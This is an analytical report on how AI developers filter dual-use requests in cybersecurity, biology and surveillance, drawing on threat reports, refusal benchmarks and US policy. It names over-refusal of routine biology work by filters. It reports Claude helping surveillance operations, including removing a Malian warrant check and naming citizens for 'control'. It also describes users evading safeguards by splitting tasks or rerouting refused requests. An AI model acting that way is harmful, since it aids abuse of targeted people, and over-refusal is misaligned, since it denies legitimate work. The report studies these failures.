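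Fable 5.1's refusal to write exploits also hinders defenders. They often have more known flaws than they can fix, and a working exploit is one way to find out which are urgent. Without the model's help, a security team has to use another model, apply for verified access or do the work by hand.

In August, Anthropic had opened another route by restricting the model's output. It offered scans through Claude Security and began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products. In both cases, customers could not prompt the model directly. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software and automate that work.

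Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Fable 5.1's classifiers fired throughout the capability tests and passed the work to the older model. That conclusion makes sense for exploit development, but it makes less sense for searching source code, which is permitted, because a user who asks only for flaws can get Fable 5.1's own answer.

Fable 5.2, released in November, kept the blocks on penetration testing and exploit generation, though they trigger less often. But its underlying model is also better at finding flaws. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Pogorelec reports, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Some of them may have appeared in the models' training data, so the scores could overstate how well either model would do on new code. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security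 firm, which found that one in six of the bugs Mythos 5.2 discovered had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried.

The July rules were meant to keep those high-uplift discoveries from the general public. If Fable 5.2 is allowed to search source code as freely as Fable 5.1, some of them are now available to anyone with an account. Anthropic could defend that by arguing that many defenders would find and fix the same flaws first. It could no longer argue, as it did in June, that other models would have found them anyway.

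## Vaccines and other biological research

In cybersecurity, Anthropic could let its models find flaws while blocking them from writing exploits. Biology offers fewer places to draw such a line, because protective research often needs the dangerous material itself. Anthropic gives two examples. Scientists make live vaccines by growing the pathogen, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

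Vaccine makers handle dangerous material to make a safe product. With captopril, the dangerous effect was also the useful one, because a sudden collapse in blood pressure can kill but a modest fall helps patients with hypertension. A filter that blocked every request about growing pathogens would obstruct vaccine development, and blocking every request about toxins would have obstructed the development of captopril.

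### How Fable 5's biology filter changed

Fable 5's classifier blocked almost every biology question at launch because Anthropic's tests had found that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

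*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocks became a running joke. Some users also reported that benign requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, mainly to describe benign uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. After it retrained the classifier on the new rules, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer many more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks.

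The 85% drop comes from Anthropic's own testing and counts fallbacks of every kind, including correct ones. If the new classifier catches every harmful request that the old one caught, then at least 85% of the old fallbacks were false positives. If it misses some of them, part of the drop came from letting harmful requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it published no miss rate for either version.

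The average also doesn't show who benefited. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the update, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Both of Anthropic's examples of beneficial work are in those fields. A student can now ask Fable 5 how a vaccine works, but a scientist developing one probably can't get much help from it. Anthropic plans to serve scientists through verified access instead.

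### Five cases without a clear purpose

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries.

| Research | Why Anthropic was concerned | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute | The classifier blocked the requests, but Claude later helped edit related documents |
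| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The knowledge could help someone create a pandemic strain | Older, weaker models helped for several weeks |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | The findings could help to weaken a virus or to strengthen one | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules for developing painkillers and other drugs | It also covered molecules that paralyse | The classifier mostly didn't intervene |
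| Redesigning toxins, largely for medical use | The user told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague | The classifier mostly didn't intervene |

In most of the five cases, Anthropic banned the accounts after Claude had helped, though ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story, could give readers the impression that a filter stopped all this work. None of the cases involved Fable 5, so they don't show how well its stricter filter works.

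The classifier allowed the venom and toxin projects by design. Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these projects involved experts working on new molecules. The venom project also closely resembles the research behind captopril. The classifier allowed the orthopoxvirus application because it was explicitly about weakening a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same findings could help someone strengthen one.

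The chikungunya scientists used a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version of this routing system because the developers presented it as a fix for needless refusals. Many honest developers have that problem, so the coding request looked harmless without information about the platform's purpose.

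Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

### Why Anthropic banned scientists it did not accuse

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in the five cases intended harm. It says nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier alone can't allow the benefits while preventing the harm.

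The users had got around Anthropic's restriction on access from certain countries, which Anthropic can enforce without knowing what the research was for. It cites this restriction as the reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases. A scientist doing the same venom research in a permitted country might still have an account. The bans therefore show little about whether Anthropic can tell defensive biology from offensive biology.

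Anthropic treated some facts as signs of danger, including the military institute's involvement and the scientists' efforts to hide their location. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks these facts prove little. He points out in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that all the pathogens in the cases are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. Scientists might hide their location because they work on a secret weapons programme, or because they want the same tools as their colleagues abroad.

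To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution, the funding and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic can see conversations that outside experts can't, but it may have little of this evidence. Outsiders can't supply it because Anthropic withheld the names.

Critics also object that a private company is making these decisions without public rules. Tom Inglesby, who heads the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, praised Anthropic for finding the cases and making them public, Gounder reports. But he called it bad news that those efforts were voluntary, and worse news that no US policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks. He told Axios that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks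 (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* adds that competition can weaken voluntary safeguards. The chikungunya platform is a small example, because its developers sent the requests elsewhere. The Belfer Center proposes that the government define safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them. This system would make the decisions more accountable and cover Anthropic's competitors too. The auditors would still need a standard for judging the research, because the system would not reveal what a particular virologist intends.

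### The purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification "for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A country can therefore legally keep a pathogen for vaccine research but not for a weapons programme.

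The Biological Weapons Convention's test depends on purpose, but its wording about types and quantities ties purpose to something an inspector could measure. A country that keeps far more of a pathogen than its vaccine research could use would need to explain why. A grant application or a computer design has no comparable quantity, so an AI filter lacks one of the Convention's best clues to purpose.

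Even with physical evidence, the test is hard to apply. The Convention has no inspectorate to check compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Anthropic's threat report mentions part of that programme, Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the overall goal. If one of them had asked an AI model for help and explained why, the explanation would have been honest but wrong, so even a model that could detect lies perfectly would have helped.

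### US rules for dangerous research

National rules usually apply at the level of a research project. Officials call life-science work "dual-use research of concern" if someone could misuse its results, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. The United States introduced its first oversight policy for such work in 2012 and has revised the rules several times.

U.S. policy on this research is currently unsettled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a new policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and research institutions had prepared for it. On May 5, the White House issued an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

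The replacement is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. Earlier rules relied on lists, but the new policy defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by its results. The definition covers research that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment.

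The federal government will not fund research that meets this definition. If a project could produce one of the outcomes, an independent review body must examine it first and recommend whether an agency should fund it. Scientists initially assess their own projects, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project raises no concern. A scientist or institution that fails to follow the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

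The definition covers unintended outcomes, so a scientist's good intentions don't exempt a project. Linder and colleagues would judge cybersecurity requests in a similar way, by what the work would do rather than why someone wants it done. The policy still allows the development of essential medical products, and reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to them against the risks.

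The policy largely leaves out work with AI models. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent in a laboratory. If the five projects in Anthropic's report had been American and had applied for federal money, the chikungunya project would probably have met the definition, and the bird flu project would at least have needed review. The venom and toxin projects were mostly computational, so the policy would probably have allowed them, as Anthropic's classifier did.

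Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous research remains in force until federal agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system exists.

Before the policy came out, EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, warned that the executive order's definition was difficult to interpret and would lead to inconsistent decisions if left unchanged. After the policy came out, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected to its broad definitions and argued that stopping some of the research they cover would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

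Other critics think the earlier rules caught too little. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the federal panel responsible for the riskiest experiments after 2017 reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. These figures could mean either that the experiments were safe or that scientists and officials seldom sent the panel the dangerous ones.

### How often expert reviewers agree

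People may disagree a lot about how to apply any given definition. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, tested this with 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. They used four real projects from iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer organisms. Each participant read a description of four to eight pages, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, and rated the project's overall risk from 1 to 5. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers rated each project.

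On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. The experts varied as much as the students did. The experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

The participants then considered eight ways to manage each project's risks, such as better security or a plan for communicating the results. Two experts who had reviewed the same project agreed on whether to recommend a measure about 60% of the time. That is worse than it sounds. The experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight measures, or about 30%. If each had chosen measures at random at that rate, two of them would still have agreed about 58% of the time:

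0.30² + 0.70² = 0.58

They agreed more often, 81% of the time, on whether to modify or stop a project, mainly because few wanted to do either. But two of the eight experts who answered for one project, which used insects to deliver protective viruses to crops, would have stopped it. Greene and colleagues calculated what this could mean for the five-person panels that US institutions must use as a minimum. If a quarter of all experts would stop the project, the chance that a random panel of five contains none of them is:

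(1 − 2/8)⁵ = 23.7%

On roughly one panel in four, no member would raise the objection, so the outcome of the review could depend on which university conducted it.

The expert participants gave the lowest average risk rating to a project that enhanced a fungus for killing cockroaches. iGEM considers that project a near miss and tightened its rules afterwards. The experts may have been right and iGEM overcautious, but nobody has a correct answer to check them against.

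The study probably overstates how much real review panels disagree, because Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects, and the reviewers worked alone and couldn't ask the scientists questions. Experts would surely agree more often on easier cases, but filtering those cases also requires the least help from experts.

### How AI models compare

Researchers have started using language models to screen large collections of biology papers for dual-use content. Testing whether a model could replace a reviewer would require giving the same proposals to models and to several independent experts, and no published study seems to have done this.

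The closest test is *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which has 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biological hazard. A model can find the hazard only by analysing the attached data. Many of the routine tasks contain alarming words. For example, one resembles work on antivenom and mentions a toxin. The researchers gave each task three times to each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

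The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Those that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Most refusals came from the developers' filters, before the model began reasoning about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

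Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to wording more than to the underlying biology. The evidence supports that, but the gap between the two refusal rates comes partly from the study's design, because the researchers filled one set with sensitive terms and kept obvious ones out of the other. The gap doesn't measure how often real filters miss real attackers. Eight of the 16 listed researchers work at two biotechnology companies, which would probably benefit from looser filters. The researchers acknowledge that a cautious developer could reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks.

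In a second version of the test, the models acted as reviewers. They had to accept or refuse each task and, if they refused, name a risk that a human reviewer had also identified. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they received the task as a request. With 138 attempts per combination, that is at most nine more correct refusals.

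Wintermute and colleagues think this suggests that reasoning may help. But in one setup, GPT-5.5 refused 20% of the routine tasks when it acted as a reviewer, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. Telling the model to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to treat any task as dangerous. Both results are tentative because the filters blocked so many tasks that few reached the models.

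In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the effect of wording by writing 47 sets of three nearly identical protein-design requests that differ in the biological target. In one set, the user wants a protein that will attach to a normal human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. The refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

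A refusal rate can't show whether a model notices the difference between the targets, so the researchers also used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that refuses 90% of both dual-use and harmless requests scores 0, and so does one that refuses neither. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so it had apparently become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

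This measure counts a refusal as correct when the target is a controlled toxin or pathogen, even though a protein that attaches to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. A model can therefore get a high score by refusing protective research on controlled toxins and pathogens. Weidener and colleagues have shown that some models distinguish between targets, which is easier than distinguishing between defensive and offensive uses of the same target.

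Their results do suggest that Anthropic's filters were consistent. Almost all (99.8%) of the Anthropic models' refusals had the same recorded reason, a safety policy, which fits a standard filter better than case-by-case judgement. In a smaller test, the researchers changed the general instructions given to the models before each request. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A reliable filter should be this stable, but a filter that blocks nearly everything would be too.

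Over-refusal appears to be a minor problem in other tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a benchmark from SecureBio with 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 benign ones that it should answer. Beam, a model tested in November, responded correctly to 97.2% of the benign requests, and the 12 models it was compared with scored between 97.7% and 100%. Beam scored only 64.6% on the high-risk requests, but this was the second-best result among the 13 models.

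The benign requests in SecureBio's benchmark are scientific questions, some about sensitive topics, while the routine tasks in Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark are professional research, often with data attached. The tests also cover different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the contrast matches what happened to Fable 5 in August. Developers have found it much easier to stop blocking people who ask about biology than to decide which biologists to help.

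## Surveillance

A request for surveillance software may contain nothing that sounds dangerous, whereas a biologist's request usually names an organism or a toxin and a security engineer's often mentions a flaw or an exploit. Someone might ask for code that collects social media posts or a map that shows where a vehicle has been. Businesses use such tools to follow complaints about a product or find a lost delivery van, but the same tools can find a missing child or a dissident in hiding. Whether they protect or harm people depends on who is watching whom, whether the person being watched has agreed, and what the law allows. A request for code or data analysis includes little of this information.

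Scoring requests by their technical content therefore works worse here than in cybersecurity. Linder and colleagues treat rare expertise as a warning sign and frequent honest use as reassuring, so a program that sorts posts by topic would seem safe on both measures. But surveillance agencies are often shorter of staff than of expertise. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups. The unit once needed many teams of analysts, but it is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The assistant provides cheap labour, which a filter for dangerous knowledge will miss.

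### A request to match faces

Suppose a user asks a model to write software that takes a photograph of one person and reports every time that face appears on any of 200 cameras. A search team might want it to find a child lost in a railway station, and a police unit might want it to follow the organiser of a protest.

| Fact | Protective case | Abusive case | Could the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
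| Who is in the photograph | A missing child | A protest organiser | Rarely, unless the user says |
| Who runs the system | A search team | A secret police unit | Only if the user says, or the developer has checked the account |
| Consent | The parents asked for the search | The organiser doesn't know about it | No |
| Legal authority | A court order for this search | None | The user could upload an order, but the model couldn't verify it |
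| Size of the watch list | One person | Thousands of people | Often, from the code or data |
| Storage | The system deletes footage once the child is safe | The system keeps everything | Often, from the settings |
| Oversight | An outsider can review every search | Searches leave no record | Often, from the design |
| What follows a match | Staff take the child home | Police detain the organiser | No |

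The model can often see how the system is built, which is evidence of its purpose. Finding one lost child doesn't require a watch list of 10,000 people or permanent storage, so a model could ask why the user wants these features, or write the software without them. But the police unit could also use the one-person version to follow one organiser at a time. A larger list can also be innocent, for example if it comes from a national register of missing children.

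Even the protective version scans the face of every passer-by without their consent. Most people would probably accept this for an hour while a child is missing. They might object if the cameras kept matching faces afterwards, even though the code could be the same.

### Surveillance cases in Anthropic's threat report

The September 2026 threat report that covers the five biology cases also describes surveillance operations that Anthropic disrupted between January and July. The largest was in Mali. Anthropic believes that one consultant, working with the state intelligence service, used Claude as the main engineer for a platform covering all three of the country's mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. The platform collected call records, text messages and voice calls, and could produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number.

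Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the user's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes the dossiers. That change is visible in the code, so Claude had unusually good evidence of abuse even without knowing who the targets were. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not shut down the platform, which runs on the customer's own computers with a different model.

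In most of the other cases, the users revealed their purpose through the people they targeted or the documents they wanted:

| Users | What they wanted from Claude | What gave the purpose away |
|---|---|---|
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Tools for identifying social media users, and analysis of 155,216 tweets | Content and targets: a data-harvesting browser extension disguised as a prayer-times tool, and a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts |
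| A probable contractor for Chinese state security | Profiles of people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur armed units, and messages to recruit them | Targets and content: notes on who had money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang |
| A Chinese religious affairs desk | Dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Targets and content: a template with a space for leverage over each person |
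| Users linked to Chinese police and state security | Daily briefings, and guidance on controlling named citizens | Customer and targets: official jargon and the names of petitioners and activists |
| A probable contractor for Chinese officials | Daily briefings that scored news by political sensitivity | Customer and pattern: an instruction to act as a government analyst, and 15 to 30 or more articles a day |
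| A commercial vendor, apparently S2T | The location and political leanings of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Content: people sorted by political loyalty in the style of a government report |
| An Iran-linked group | Automated profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Targets: a list of names that the group already had |

Claude refused several requests from the Syria operation, including help with covert interrogation. It also refused the two Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. Another Iranian user was building malware to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of that user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web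 development.

Some of the software would have been hard to recognise as abusive in any case. One Iran-linked account had Claude design parts of a system that combined licence-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers. A licence-plate reader on its own is an ordinary product that car parks use.

Some failures occurred even though the model could see the customer, the targets and the purpose. One user linked to the Chinese police asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent, and Claude refused. After another attempt, it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements. In another case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Better training could prevent more of these mistakes, but it would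 help much less with the licence-plate reader.

### What OpenAI's investigators found

OpenAI's cases are similar, although the users more often wanted documents about surveillance than help carrying it out. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to attend human rights demonstrations and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. Another account in the group used ChatGPT to debug code for the tool. The stated customer and use revealed the tool's purpose much more clearly than the code alone would have. The tool mostly relied on a version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, so banning the accounts could not disable it.

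OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted a proposal for comparing transport bookings with police records. An airline or a border agency might ask for a similar proposal to catch people traffickers. This one was for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected to Uyghurs, and its title named that group. Another user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information and didn't identify the organisers.

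OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two cases in which the evidence built up over many requests. In one, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on a campaign against dissidents. The reports described more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. Editing reports is usually harmless, but their contents revealed what the user's colleagues were doing. The campaign mainly involved harassment and covert influence, with surveillance as one part.

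In the other case, users asked for information about people in the United States and the locations of federal buildings. They drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, but they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China and mostly worked during mainland business hours. This pattern of use revealed more about them than any single question did.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described a request for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". The account's prompts repeatedly used vocabulary from China's public security system. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. Safe-completion training encourages this kind of partial refusal. The collection advice was probably the more sensitive half of the request, but storage advice still helps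 someone who already has the data.

OpenAI says much of the activity it investigates is in a "gray zone", where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. As with other log reviews, its bans mostly come after a user has received help.

The published cases probably make surveillance look easier to recognise than it is. Officials wanted briefings in their own format, so they pasted in their templates and told the model who they worked for. An agency that removed the names and asked only for the software would be much harder to catch, and its requests would be less likely to appear in a threat report.

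### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling, and uses that violate civil liberties or human rights. It specifically prohibits profiling, scoring or building dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents. OpenAI banned the Peer Review accounts in February 2025, citing a rule against "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", Axios reported.

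"Non-consensual" and "unauthorized" are different tests. Consent comes from the person being watched, so a ban on non-consensual surveillance, read literally, would stop the police from looking for a kidnapper. Whether surveillance is unauthorized depends on who has the power to authorise it. If the government has that power, a secret police unit can pass the test by approving its own monitoring. A workable rule needs more than either word, and Anthropic partly provides this by referring to civil liberties and particular groups of targets.

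Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a US appeals court opinion, reports that Anthropic also loosened its terms for governments' national security work. It kept two contractual prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". The second, as quoted, protects only Americans, so a foreigner whom a US agency is watching would have to rely on some other part of the terms.

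### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Defense Department fought publicly over those two prohibitions in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term, and the company refused the day before the deadline. In March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

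The Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how it uses its tools in a national security emergency, S&P Global reports. It also argued that a restricted model might fail during an operation. Anthropic replied that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

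If the law already banned all mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic's clause would add no restriction beyond "any lawful use." The two sides must therefore disagree either about legal surveillance that Anthropic would call mass surveillance, or about who decides what counts. The Pentagon has a good argument on the second point, because voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while Anthropic answers to neither voters nor soldiers when it interprets its own contract.

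Anthropic's case is stronger where the law does not yet account for the technology. A law might allow an agency to hold millions of records because, when legislators wrote it, nobody could read them all. A model that can read them removes this practical protection without changing the law. Legislators could restore the protection, but until they do, a contract clause may be the only limit.

The courts have split on the government's response. On August 27, a federal judge in San Francisco permanently blocked one designation on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds, MeriTalk reports. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its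 views. Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither determines whether a surveillance programme protects people.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) concluded in November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, after looking at three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

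### Whose safety counts

Surveillance can be defensive and offensive at once because the people it protects are often not the people it watches. Suppose a city's face-matching system prevents 50 robberies a year and frightens 2,000 people away from demonstrations. The mayor and the demonstrators could agree on both numbers and still disagree about whether the system is defensive. More information would not settle the argument, because they disagree about how much each group's safety should count.

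The Syria case is hard for this reason. China designates the Uyghur armed units there as terrorists, and many governments recruit informants inside groups they regard as terrorist, so a Chinese official could sincerely describe the work as protective. The people being watched would see it as an attack, especially since the operation looked for targets whose relatives in Xinjiang the Chinese authorities could threaten. Anthropic's objection is easier to defend for the same user's other work, which included a plan to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad.

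A developer could avoid this judgement by following the law of the customer's country. That would have ruled out the Malian platform, which the consultant designed to get around a court-order requirement, but it would help little against a government whose laws permit the surveillance of peaceful critics. A human rights standard covers those governments too, but a private company then has to decide which states, including its own, are violating rights. None of the surveillance cases above involves a US agency, but Anthropic's disagreement with the US government over surveillance became public through a contract dispute.

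The developer could also look for limits that most people would want whichever side they were on, such as a named target, a court order, a deletion date and a way to complain. This seems the most promising standard for a model, because some of these limits appear in the software's design. Applying it would have revealed the missing warrant check in Mali. But a compliant judge can still sign an order against a dissident, and a government that knows the standard can build in these features and then ignore them.

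Anthropic can sometimes avoid judging whether surveillance is defensive or offensive by enforcing its restrictions on where people may use Claude, as it did with some of the biologists. It cited those restrictions when it banned the two Iranian units. It would have to make that judgement if the user were a police force in a permitted country.

### What a test of surveillance requests would need

Threat reports can't provide error rates because investigators list only the abuse they found and don't count the search teams that a model turned away. The finding that a model refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests comes from one user and includes no benign requests for comparison.

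A useful experiment would use sets of nearly identical requests, as Weidener and colleagues did for protein design, and change one fact at a time. The face-matching request could name a missing child, a patient with dementia, a suspected kidnapper or a protest organiser. Other versions would keep the target and change the customer or the legal authority. Some should reverse the usual roles, for example by having human rights investigators identify soldiers in footage of a massacre. A model that refuses every request containing the word "face" would do badly on this test, and so would one that complies with every request mentioning the police.

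The test would also need requests with no stated purpose, because these are probably the most common kind. They have no single correct answer, so researchers could measure whether the model asks about the purpose or builds in limits such as deletion and a record of searches. For a model working as a software agent, they could hide the evidence in the project itself, such as a setting that switches off a warrant check. Longer tests should spread one surveillance system over many sessions, since Claude's safeguards became less consistent under those conditions.

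Labeling the requests would be the hardest part of building a surveillance benchmark. In the cybersecurity benchmark, three researchers could rate how much a demonstration would help an attacker, and even they often disagreed. Police officers might label a surveillance request protective when exiled journalists would label it abusive. Researchers should recruit both kinds of reviewer from several countries and publish each group's ratings separately. If they averaged the ratings into one correct answer, a model could score well by matching the larger group's ratings.

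## Checking who is asking

A developer can check customers in advance to learn some of what the text of the codebase scan leaves out. Under verified access, the developer loosens safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering this in the first half of 2026. Many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

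A check makes the group of users safer only if attackers fail it more often than defenders do. If the odds are the number of attackers for each defender, then:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of attackers who pass / share of defenders who pass)

A developer can make a scheme much harder to join without making its members any more trustworthy. If a check rejects 90% of attackers and 90% of defenders, the ratio of attackers to defenders is the same among those admitted as among those who applied. If it rejects 90% of attackers but only 10% of defenders, that ratio falls to a ninth of what it was.

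### OpenAI's three levels in May 2026

OpenAI launched its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It then set up automated identity checks so that thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams could join, according to *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a summary of OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the scheme had by May. An ordinary account got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. A defender who passed OpenAI's vetting got the same model with classifiers that blocked less, and could use it to find vulnerabilities, analyse malware and check patches. The third level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, offered in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. It would also help with authorised penetration testing. OpenAI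 had trained it mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The third level came with stronger verification and more account controls. From June 1, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead attest that their staff used a phishing-resistant login method. OpenAI said its safeguards would still block approved defenders from malicious activity such as stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

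In OpenAI's comparison of access levels, an ordinary account that asked GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of a published flaw got only a warning or a partial refusal. When an account with trusted access sent the same request, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration, tested it and documented how to reduce the risk. The underlying model was the same, so the difference came from the account's status. A text filter could not have supplied that information about the 990 defenders and 10 attackers.

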